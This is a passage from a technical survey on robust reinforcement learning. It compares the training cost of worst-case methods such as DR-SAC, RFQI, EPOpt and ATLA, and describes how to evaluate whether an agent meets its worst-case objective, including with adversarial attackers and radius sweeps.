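| KL with a generative model (DR-SAC) | Dataset | $m$, generated | 5 | Dual, autoencoder |
| Plug-in estimate from a simulator | 1× | $m$, simulated | One scalar search | None |
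| Multilevel Monte Carlo | 1× | 6 on average at $\beta = 0.6$ | Three scalar searches | None |
| Double-sampling set | 1× | $m$, usually 2 | None | None |
| Resampling towards the worst next state | $m$ simulator calls per step | 1 | None if $\eta$ is fixed | None |
| Double-loop robust gradient | Known model | All | A new search per policy update | None, or a parameterised adversary |
| Domain randomisation; expectile critic | 1× | 1 | None | None |
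| Worst episodes (EPOpt) | $1/\varepsilon$× for equal kept episodes | 1 | None | None |
| Worst of three simulators (robust MPO) | 1× | 3, simulated | None | None |
| Force adversary (RARL) | 2× with equal data | 1 | Adversary's own updates | Adversary |
| Action-robust adversary | 1× | 1 | 1 per 10 agent updates | Adversary |
| Parameter adversary (M2TD3) | 1× | 1 | 1 per policy update | None |
| Adversarial learned model (RAMBO, ROMB) | Dataset | Generated | Model updates | One or more models |
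| SA-regularisation, RADIAL, Advis | 1× | 1 | A bound computation or a short search | None |
| Worst-case critic (WocaR-RL) | 1× | 1 | 50 | Second critic |
| Observation attacker (ATLA, PA-ATLA) | 2× with equal data | 1 | Attacker's own updates | Attacker's policy and critic |

RARL's adversary learns from its own episodes. The action-robust adversary and M2TD3's parameter search need no extra episodes because they learn through a critic that the agent trains anyway.

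Chen and colleagues also classify methods by whether they need perturbed environments, an adversarial network or a learned dynamics model. They do not count dual networks as an additional component, so they list none for RFQI.

### Training times for DR-SAC and RFQI

Cui and colleagues measured the following training times, in minutes, for their own algorithm and three others.

| Algorithm | Cartpole | LunarLander | Reacher |
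|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (ordinary) | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| DR-SAC (robust) | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| FQI (ordinary) | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| RFQI (robust) | 93 | 238 | 159 |

DR-SAC took 2 to 2.5 times as long as SAC, while RFQI took 11 to 14 times as long as FQI. These figures come from the DR-SAC paper's own experiments, which used a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. The ratios are therefore more useful than the absolute times, though they also depend on how well each program was written.

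Cui and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the inner minimisation. RFQI's code takes 1,000 gradient steps to fit its dual network at each update, and DR-SAC takes 5. To test the explanation, they reduced RFQI's inner steps on LunarLander and measured the return without perturbations:

| Algorithm | Inner steps | Minutes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFQI | 5 | 12 | 175.9 |
| RFQI | 10 | 21 | 181.9 |
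| RFQI | 100 | 139 | 192.9 |
| RFQI | 1,000 | 238 | 201.2 |
| DR-SAC | 5 | 36 | 240.0 |

Going from 1,000 inner steps to 5 cut RFQI's running time by 95% and its return by only 13%, though they call the loss of performance sharp. With 5 inner steps, RFQI was three times as fast as DR-SAC. The times also don't fit the assumption that every inner step takes equally long. Going from 5 steps to 10 added 9 minutes, and at that rate 1,000 steps would take about 30 hours instead of 4. RFQI with 5 inner steps also finished sooner than FQI, which has no dual network to fit. The runs probably differed in something besides the inner steps, such as the total number of updates. The test leaves out perturbed environments, so it doesn't show how many inner steps robustness requires.

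Learning one dual function is much faster than solving for $\eta$ separately at every state-action pair. On Pendulum, 10,000 updates with the learned function took 4.7 minutes, under 2% of the 260 minutes needed for 8,000 updates with separate searches. With 256 pairs in each batch, the slower version ran about two million searches, calling a general-purpose optimiser for each one and taking between 7 and 8 milliseconds each time. Part of the difference is due to this implementation. Each search is over one number and has a single peak, so searching for the whole batch in parallel on the graphics card would probably be much faster.

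Replacing the autoencoder with a diffusion model gave comparable robustness but made training take at least 4.5 times as long, because a diffusion model passes each sample through its network many times. Normalising flows, another kind of generative model, gave unstable results on Pendulum even without perturbations. Cui and colleagues do not say how many next states they generated per backup, so readers cannot calculate the training time per generated state.

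Tuning the radius can take more computing time than the robust backup itself. Cui and colleagues tried ten radii on Pendulum, four each on Cartpole and LunarLander, and three each on Reacher and HalfCheetah. With one run per radius, the search on LunarLander takes 144 minutes, nine times as long as one SAC run. An engineer who can derive the radius from a known change in the dynamics (section 2) avoids most of this computation.

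### Training times for methods that resist observation attacks

Andam and colleagues timed their Advis method and its competitors on HalfCheetah. The table gives each method's total training time relative to ordinary PPO, and the share of that time spent collecting and processing environment data.

| Method | Time relative to PPO | Share spent on data |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 21% |
| Advis, five parallel environments | 0.74 | 29% |
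| Advis, batches close to the baselines' | 1.42 | 25% |
| SA-regularisation | 1.86 | 17% |
| RADIAL | 2.03 | 16% |
| WocaR-RL | 2.11 | 15% |
| ATLA | 2.14 | 30% |
| PA-ATLA | 3.87 | 62% |

Advis adds work to PPO but took only 0.74 times as long, and that saving can only come from larger batches. It is fairer to compare the second version of Advis with SA-regularisation, and Advis took 24% less time. The ratios to PPO are less reliable because SA-regularisation collects data exactly as PPO does but took 50% longer to do it, so the two runs probably differed in some other setting.

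Among these methods, only ATLA and PA-ATLA need extra environment steps. In Andam and colleagues' pseudocode, the agent and the attacker collect separate episodes, and the program counts their steps separately. A run of two million agent steps therefore uses about four million environment steps, so at equal training length these two methods used about twice as much simulation as the others. Andam and colleagues also tried ACoE (Adversarial Counterfactual Error), which trains two extra networks, but left it out of the results because it had not converged after two million steps.

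Giving an attacker less to learn can increase computing time. PA-ATLA's attacker has fewer outputs to learn than ATLA's, but it must compute a gradient at every attacked step to produce an observation, and PA-ATLA took 3.7 times as long as ATLA to collect data.

Attackers also add settings to tune. The search grids had up to 72 combinations for SA-regularisation and up to 324 for PA-ATLA. A full training run for every combination would take about 144 million environment steps in total for SA-regularisation and 1.3 billion for PA-ATLA.

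The number of steps in an inner search is a poor measure of its quality. Andam and colleagues compared two ways to find the observation that changes the policy most. One step of power iteration, which estimates the direction in which the policy is most sensitive, gave a better estimate than ten steps of noisy gradient search.

### A budget from one million steps

Suppose ordinary training takes one million environment steps, divided into 50 updates of 20 episodes with 1,000 steps each. Domain randomisation takes the same number of steps, plus a little computing time to reset the simulator's parameters.

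EPOpt at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ keeps one episode in ten, so it has to run 200 episodes per update to keep 20, which takes ten million steps in all. The total falls to 5.5 million if the first half of the updates use $\varepsilon = 1$, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did when they compared values of $\varepsilon$. They ran the same 240 episodes per update at every $\varepsilon$, up to 48 million steps over 200 updates, and accepted smaller batches after the selection. With a tenth of the episodes, the gradient is roughly three times as noisy.

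For an agent that trains on one million steps, an adversary that trains on as much data doubles the total to two million. A backup that uses ten simulated next states per transition needs about ten million simulator calls if the program draws the states once and stores them with the transition. An off-policy learner that updates on 256 stored transitions after every step, and draws ten new next states for each transition each time, would make about 2.6 billion calls.

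Simulator calls don't translate directly into time. If the simulator accounts for a share $f$ of ordinary training time, and a method multiplies simulator calls by $k$ and network updates by $u$, its training time relative to the ordinary agent's is about

$$f k + (1-f)\,u.$$

PPO's share on HalfCheetah was about 0.2. A detailed simulator with contact forces or camera images might account for 0.9.

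| Change to the baseline | Simulator calls | Relative time, $f = 0.2$ | Relative time, $f = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1 million | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adversary with equal data | 2 million | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Three simulators per backup | 3 million | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| EPOpt, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for the second half | 5.5 million | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo, $\beta = 0.6$ | 6 million on average | 2.0 | 5.5 |
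| EPOpt, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ throughout | 10 million | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| Ten next states per backup | 10 million | 2.8 | 9.1 |

With a fast simulator, discarding nine out of ten episodes increases training time less than threefold, because the network never trains on the discarded ones. The time estimates for using several next states are slightly low, because the critic has to evaluate each state.

If the million calls are a hard limit, the training data shrinks by the same factors. EPOpt learns from 100 episodes instead of 1,000, the agent facing an adversary gets half a million steps, and the learner with ten next states per backup trains on 100,000 transitions.

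### When a shortcut changes the objective

A shortcut changes the objective, and not only the speed of training, if keeping it would still make the values settle on something other than the stated worst case even when the rest of the training has unlimited data and time.

DR-SAC's five inner steps mainly affect speed. The dual network keeps its weights between updates, so it can catch up once the critic stops changing. Until then, its errors lower the targets. An adversary that gets few updates can also catch up, unless the agent keeps changing too fast.

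Drawing two next states instead of many changes the objective for a chi-square ball. In the running example, the plug-in backup averages 8.72 instead of 8.05, however long training continues. Fixing $\eta$ instead of fitting it also changes the objective, because the radius then varies from state to state (section 6). The short windows in Advis change what it estimates, because they leave out part of an attack's long-term effect (section 9). Raising EPOpt's $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the number of steps from ten million to two million, but with the ten simulators of section 7, the fast policy then scores higher than the steady one.

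On a continuing task with a contamination set, an ordinary learner with a smaller discount factor finds the same optimal policies as the robust one (section 2), with no extra samples, updates or computing time.

For the other cases, practitioners can usually run a small experiment. They can take a few saved critics, double the number of next states or inner steps, and recompute the backups for the same state-action pairs. If the average target moves enough to change which action is best, the original number was too low.

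### Choosing a method under a fixed budget

A workable rule is to discard every method whose objective differs from the stated one, then choose the remaining method that uses the least of the scarcest resource. When simulation is slow, methods that reuse the same transitions are preferable, such as fitted dual functions or an adversary that learns through the critic. When simulation is fast and the networks are large, it is better to simulate extra episodes or next states. With a fixed dataset, only the methods marked "dataset" in the first table are suitable, and a generative model is worth the time to train only if the backup needs several next states.

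The budget also has to cover repeated runs and testing. Andam and colleagues' evaluation of six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, not counting the search for training settings. By their stated settings, training the 2,328 attackers for one agent takes about 4.2 billion environment steps, roughly 2,000 times the two million used to train the agent. Few projects have the computing time for that, but a project that spends its whole budget on training can't tell whether the extra computation made the agent more robust.

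Suppose an engineer has ten million simulator calls and wants a robot to cope with a range of friction values, each constant through an episode. EPOpt at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with the full number of kept episodes, would use all of them in one run. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 each need about one million steps per run, so three runs of each take six million. Testing the six policies at 20 friction values, with 30 episodes of 1,000 steps at each, takes another 3.6 million. Domain randomisation optimises the average score, so it serves as a baseline. M2TD3 justifies its added complexity only if its lowest score across the friction values is higher than domain randomisation's.

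That baseline can be hard to beat. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, SAC with domain randomisation performed best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. (They call it DR-SAC, but it is unrelated to Cui and colleagues' algorithm of the same name.) But each method used its own prescribed training budget, so the ranking doesn't show which one uses a fixed number of steps best. To find out, the engineer has to give every method, including the ordinary agent, the same total number of simulator calls.

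## Checking whether the trained agent meets the worst-case objective

"The agent is robust" can mean that it keeps most of its return under some perturbations, that it has a high worst-case return over the stated uncertainty set, or that its worst-case return is close to the best any policy could attain. Papers often treat these as one claim, although they need different evidence. A robot that walks with ten different torso masses may fall with an eleventh, so passing a set of tests doesn't establish a high worst-case return. A high worst-case return may still be far below the best attainable one. If the uncertainty set is so large that every policy fails in the worst case, an agent can attain the best possible worst-case return and still be useless.

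Let $J(\pi)$ be the lowest return of policy $\pi$ over the stated set, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy with the highest $J$. The robust objective gap of $\pi$ is $J(\pi_0) - J(\pi)$. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu and colleagues define the same gap for attacks on observations instead of changes in the dynamics, and call it exploitability.

### Splitting the gap into five errors

Replacing the parts of an exact solver with those of the training program, one at a time, can help show where a gap comes from. Each replacement produces a new policy.

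| Policy | What produces it | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | Exact solution for the stated set | None |
| $\pi_1$ | Exact solution for the set in the code | Set mismatch |
| $\pi_2$ | The same, with the average of the sampled backups | Backup bias |
| $\pi_3$ | The same, with values fitted by the network | Function approximation |
| $\pi_4$ | The same, with the program's limited search for the worst case | Unfinished inner minimisation |
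| $\pi_5$ | The trained agent | Policy optimisation error |

The gap is then the sum of the five losses,

$$J(\pi_0) - J(\pi_5) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[J(\pi_{i-1}) - J(\pi_i)\big],$$

where every $J$ uses the stated set. Set mismatch can't be negative, because no policy has a higher $J$ than $\pi_0$. The other terms can be negative when errors cancel. For example, a set that is too large makes the agent too cautious, and an optimistic backup may undo some of that caution. The split also depends on the order of the replacements, so it is a guide for debugging and not a unique accounting.

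Only errors that change the policy contribute to the gap. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action worth 8.5 and the risky action from the running example, which has a worst case of 8.05 over a chi-square ball of radius 0.1. Using a one-sample backup, the agent values the risky action at 9 and takes it. The value error is 0.95 and the gap is 0.45. If the safe action were worth only 7, the value error would be the same but the gap would be zero, because the risky action would be the right choice.

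### Reading the code and solving a small version

The first check is to write down the uncertainty set that the code uses, including the model at its centre, the distance and its units, whether the disturbance can change at every step, and what the adversary sees before it chooses. The paper that introduced a method may not settle these questions, because the code can differ from it. Andam and colleagues, for example, found that RADIAL's original code optimises a different loss from the published one. The code takes the minimum over terms computed with the lower bound, the upper bound and the unperturbed action probability, then blends the result with the ordinary loss.

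A quick test is to run the program on a backup with a known answer. In the running example, the next state is worth 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, so the program should return a worst-case average of about 8.05 for a chi-square radius of 0.1. Other results indicate particular faults.

| Average backup | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| 9.00 | The program solves the dual separately for each sampled next state |
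| 8.95 | It learns $\tau$ but takes the square root separately for each sample |
| 8.72 | It estimates the probabilities from only two draws |
| 8.53 | It clips negative one-transition estimates to 0 |
| 6.68 | It doesn't let $\tau$ exceed the highest value |

The next check is to shrink the task until exact robust dynamic programming can solve it. A pendulum with 40 angles and 40 speeds has 1,600 states, few enough for a table. Robust value iteration gives the best attainable worst-case return, and the same recursion with the trained policy's actions gives that policy's worst-case return. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, both values are exact up to rounding, and their difference is the policy's gap on the small task. If a parameter stays fixed through an episode, the engineer should instead evaluate the policy at each parameter value, because the recursion would let the parameter change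 at every step.

If the learned values are well above the exact ones, the backup may be optimistic or the search may have missed the worst model. If they are well below, the dual function may be poorly fitted, or taking the minimum over several critics may have added pessimism. If the values are accurate but the policy still has a large gap, the actor is the likely cause. Replacing the learned parts with exact ones, one at a time, then measures each term of the decomposition.

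A small task tests the code better than it tests the neural network. A table with a separate entry for every state has no approximation error, so the engineer should also run the full network on the small task. Even if the network is accurate on that task's 1,600 states, it may be inaccurate on a robot with 17 sensors.

### Attacking the frozen policy

On the full task, the engineer freezes the policy and trains new adversaries from scratch, because the one used in training may have adapted to an earlier version of the agent. Against a frozen policy, choosing the worst dynamics from a rectangular set is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward negated. Apart from sampling error, the agent's return against each adversary is an upper bound on its worst-case return, so the lowest return gives the tightest bound.

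The number of attackers matters because their training settings do. The 2,328 attackers per agent in Andam and colleagues' evaluation compare with the 30 to 200 that they describe as typical of earlier work. Their search grids contain 776 combinations of settings, each with three seeds:

| Attack | What it learns | Combinations | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | A policy that names a harmful target action | 432 | 1,296 |
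| SA-RL | A policy that outputs a false observation | 200 | 600 |
| Robust SARSA | A critic that shows which observations do harm | 144 | 432 |

In one study, researchers trained six defences and attacked each with all 432 PA-AD combinations to test whether the same attackers would be strong against every agent. The strongest 5% for each defence, about 22 combinations, overlapped little. An attacker tuned against one agent may therefore be weak against another and make that agent look more robust than it is.

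A small random search has the same problem. Thirty combinations drawn at random from the 432 have about an 80% chance of including one of the strongest 22, but only a 7% chance of including the strongest one. How much this matters depends on how much the strongest attackers differ in strength. When Andam and colleagues tried random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 combinations for Robust SARSA, none beat the full grid, though larger searches came closer. They ran this comparison only against PA-ATLA agents. A practical approach is to plot the lowest return against the number of attackers and keep adding attackers while it is still falling.

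Averaging over attackers can hide the failure the test is meant to find. In a comparison of five agents under the 432 PA-AD attacks, one agent had no catastrophic returns, but another ranked first by both mean and median return even though some attacks made it fail completely. Andam and colleagues recommend using the minimum return, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers, which is a CVaR over attackers rather than over episodes as in EPOpt.

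Their own scores have a similar weakness. Each score is the interquartile mean of the episode returns under one attacker, which discards the best and worst quarters. If an attack reduced the return from 1,000 to 0 in one episode out of five, the mean would be 800 but the interquartile mean would still be 1,000. The worst-case objective uses the ordinary mean, so their lowest scores can overstate the worst-case return even when they test thousands of attackers.

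Taking the minimum over many noisy averages causes an error in the opposite direction, making the agent's worst-case return look lower than it is. Suppose 2,328 attackers are equally strong, returns have a standard deviation of 1,000, and each attacker runs for 1,000 episodes. The lowest average would then be about 110 below the true value by chance. Running the strongest attacker again on new episodes removes this bias. The final score should also use different attackers from those used to choose the agent's training settings.

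Published scores for the same defence can differ widely. For WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah with an attack budget of 0.15, Liu and colleagues report a return of 4,269 under PA-AD, their strongest attack. Andam and colleagues' lowest score for the method at the same budget is −89. The two groups trained different agents with different code, and Andam and colleagues left out the original method's SA-regularisation, so the number of attackers is only one possible reason for the gap. Still, a return under attack is hard to interpret without a description of the search used to find the attack.

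### Bounding the distance from the best policy

Strong attackers test the worst-case return, but they don't reveal how much better another policy could do. For sets of dynamics, one further experiment helps. For any model $P$ in the stated set,

$$J(\pi_0) \le \max_{\pi} R(\pi, P),$$

because the worst case of $\pi_0$ is no higher than its return under $P$, which is no higher than the best return under $P$. The engineer can therefore freeze the strongest attacker's dynamics and train an ordinary agent in them. If the new agent earns only slightly more than the robust agent does there, little room for improvement remains. If it earns much more, either the robust agent has a large gap or the frozen dynamics are easy for an agent that knows them in advance. The result is an estimate, since the ordinary agent may not reach the best return and the attacker may not have found the worst model.

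A lower bound on $J(\pi)$ is harder to obtain. If a function $V$ satisfies $V(s) \le (T^\pi V)(s)$ in every state, then $V$ is at most the policy's worst-case value, because applying $T^\pi$ repeatedly never lowers $V$ and converges to that value. A program can check this condition in every state if $V$ is stored in a table, but only in sampled states if $V$ is a neural network, which gives evidence but no guarantee.

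Comparing agents can also reveal a large gap. Liu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that switches among five policies (section 9), none of them trained purely for the worst case. Under PA-AD, it did better than three methods designed for the strongest attack. The table shows the best of the three, WocaR-RL.

| Task | WocaR-RL under PA-AD | Five policies under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,579 | 2,896 |
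| Walker2d | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 4,312 |

An improvement as large as the one on Walker2d would be surprising if the worst-case methods had come close to their own objective. A plausible explanation is that training against the strongest attack can stop at a poor local optimum, where no small change to the policy helps. The scores don't prove this, because they come from learned attackers and are therefore only upper bounds on each agent's worst-case score. The adaptive agent also had an advantage because it could try its policies for up to 800 episodes against a fixed attacker and settle on the best one. It took about twice as long to train.

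### Sweeping the radius and testing other explanations

Training agents at several radii, including zero, shows whether the uncertainty set has any effect. At radius zero, the robust program should reproduce the ordinary agent. If its agent does better, something else in the program caused the improvement. If the policy hardly changes as the radius grows, the set may contain only the nominal model, as with a KL ball around a deterministic simulator, or the backup may no longer be robust. If the return collapses as soon as the radius is positive, the radius may be in the wrong units or the penalty may be compounding over a long horizon.

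The engineer should test every agent at every radius. If training were perfect, the agent trained at a given radius would have the highest worst-case return at that radius. If an agent trained at radius 0.05 gets a higher discounted return than the radius-zero agent under the nominal dynamics, the radius-zero agent has not finished learning, and the comparison is not evidence of robustness.

A paper that reports results at only one test radius can also give a misleading impression of one method's advantage over another. On Hopper, Andam and colleagues used Robust SARSA to attack agents trained with Advis and with SA-regularisation. Advis led by 640 points at a radius of 0.05, by 250 at 0.075 and by 37 at 0.1.

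Several ordinary changes can produce gains that look like robustness, so each needs its own comparison with the same total number of simulator steps:

| Other explanation | Comparison agent |
|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | Ordinary agent with a lower discount factor, such as $\gamma(1-\rho)$ for total variation |
| Added noise | Ordinary agent trained on the same noisy or generated next states |
| Pessimism from several critics | Ordinary agent with the same number of critics and the same minimum |
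| Varied dynamics | Domain randomisation over the same simulators |
| Memory or a larger network | Ordinary agent with the same network |

If one of these ordinary agents performs as well as the robust one, the experiment gives no evidence that the worst-case backup helped. The ordinary agent may then be the better choice because it is simpler. The DR-SAC experiments omitted one such comparison, with an ordinary agent trained on generated next states.

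### A worked case with invented returns

All returns in this example are invented. A simulated robot's motors ignore a command with probability 0.1. The stated uncertainty set is a KL ball of radius 0.05, which lets an adversary raise this probability to about 0.207 in states of its choice. The robust program uses two critics and the ordinary program uses one. Every agent trains on the same number of simulator steps, and the standard error of each score is about 10.

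| Agent | Failure rate 0.1 | Constant rate 0.207 | Strongest of 10 attackers | Strongest of 300 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 700 | 610 | 430 |
| Robust, radius 0.05 | 880 | 790 | 720 | 540 |
| Robust program, radius 0 | 885 | 780 | 705 | 530 |
| Ordinary with two critics | 885 | 775 | 700 | 525 |
| Ordinary with a shorter horizon | 850 | 720 | 640 | 450 |
| Domain randomisation over failure rates | 890 | 800 | 715 | 535 |

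At a constant failure rate of 0.207, the robust agent beats the ordinary one by 90 points, so it copes better with this perturbation. Its estimated worst-case return is 720 with 10 attackers but falls to 540 with 300. It still leads the ordinary agent by 110 points, which would look convincing in a paper that compared only those two agents.

The radius-zero agent, however, scores 530, and adding a second critic to the ordinary agent gives 525. The KL ball accounts for at most about 10 points, which is within the noise. On a small version of the task, the engineer finds the learned values match the ordinary values instead of the robust ones. The program takes the logarithm in the KL dual separately for each transition, which removes the robustness from the backup.

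After the engineer corrects the backup and retrains, the agent scores 610 against the strongest of 300 new attackers, while the radius-zero agent still scores 530. An ordinary agent trained in the strongest attacker's dynamics scores 640 there. If the attack and the ordinary agent's training were both close to optimal, the robust agent's gap is at most about 30. The corrected results support all three claims, while the original results supported only the claim about a particular perturbation.

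### RobustRLlib's results

Chen and colleagues tested a wide range of perturbations but reported averages instead of searching for the worst case. Their main comparison runs 14 of RobustRLlib's 17 robust methods and six standard methods on 220 of the 273 perturbation settings. Another 44 settings change one part of the Hopper task at a time, and the remaining nine belong to tests that combine several changes. These tests use five training seeds per method and 20 episodes per setting.

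The main scores are scaled so that a reference low return is 0 and a reference high return is 100. Chen and colleagues group the perturbations into four levels. On Hopper, for instance, gravity changes by 10% at the mildest level and by 40% at the strongest. Scores fell for both groups of methods as the perturbations grew stronger, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest.

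Part of that lead comes from the base algorithms that the robust methods build on. The table compares each group with its own base algorithms and with the average of all six standard methods. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Group | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all standard methods | Methods with a matching base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learner | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 | 3 |
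| Online, changed environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changed learner | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generative model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 | 3 |

The methods with generative models look best against the standard pool, but about three quarters of their lead disappears when they are compared with implicit Q-learning, the offline algorithm they all extend. The analysis doesn't include a matching base algorithm for RFQI, the library's method with a total variation backup, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of that backup.

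Unequal training also makes the online results harder to interpret. ATLA and its regularised version trained for about five million agent steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO. Chen and colleagues kept the settings from the original ATLA work, which made the same comparison. Unlike ordinary PPO, the regularised version also has a recurrent network with a 100-step history. Its gains may come from the longer training, the memory, the attacker or the regularisation.

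A method's intended use did not reliably predict where it would perform best. Regularised ATLA, which targets false observations, performed best under both false observations and disturbed actions. The best offline method varied with the type of change. Results also depend on how closely training matches the test. SAC with domain randomisation, which performed best under changed dynamics, had trained on Hopper with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%, the same changes used at the mildest test level.

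Combined changes were harder than any single one. Chen and colleagues tested regularised ATLA and RORL, an offline method that smooths the policy and critic around each observation, and both fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Dynamics changes lowered scores the most on both Hopper and an object-pushing task. The next most harmful changes were delays on Hopper, which lowered the score by about two thirds, and moving the goal in the object-pushing task, which lowered it by about a quarter.

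In the robotics tests, policies that did well on one measure could do badly on another. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the two policies with the highest scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their actions were delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR, which also penalises uncertain safety outcomes, both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. But SPiDR kept joint strain within the limit in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation never did. All five methods used the same number of training interactions within each task, but two trained only on the nominal task while the others trained under varied conditions.

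Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. Under the strongest disturbances, the model kept 95% of its undisturbed score when gravity changed but only 33% when the images were blurred. The blur altered the images by 13%, while a brightness change seven times as large had almost no effect. A limit on the size of an image change would therefore be a poor measure of how difficult the change makes the task. The score measures how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the robot inserted the battery. The test also used only one model, so it doesn't compare ways of training for robustness.

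### What physical tests reveal about a divergence ball

Changing a robot's mass or damping tests practical robustness, but the changed robot may lie outside the paper's uncertainty set. For instance, a KL ball around a deterministic simulator contains only that simulator (section 2), so whether an agent walks or falls with a 10% heavier torso doesn't show how close it is to optimal over that ball.

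With Gaussian noise in the simulator, a KL radius of 0.05 covers shifts in the mean next state of up to about a third of a standard deviation (section 2), so the engineer can check whether the heavier torso causes a larger shift than that. The shift has to stay within the limit for every state and action, because a single larger one puts the robot outside the uncertainty set.

A robot inside the ball is only one of its members, so a high return on it doesn't rule out worse dynamics elsewhere in the ball. A low return means the agent's worst-case return is at least as low, but it doesn't show that the agent is far from optimal, because every other policy may do just as badly.
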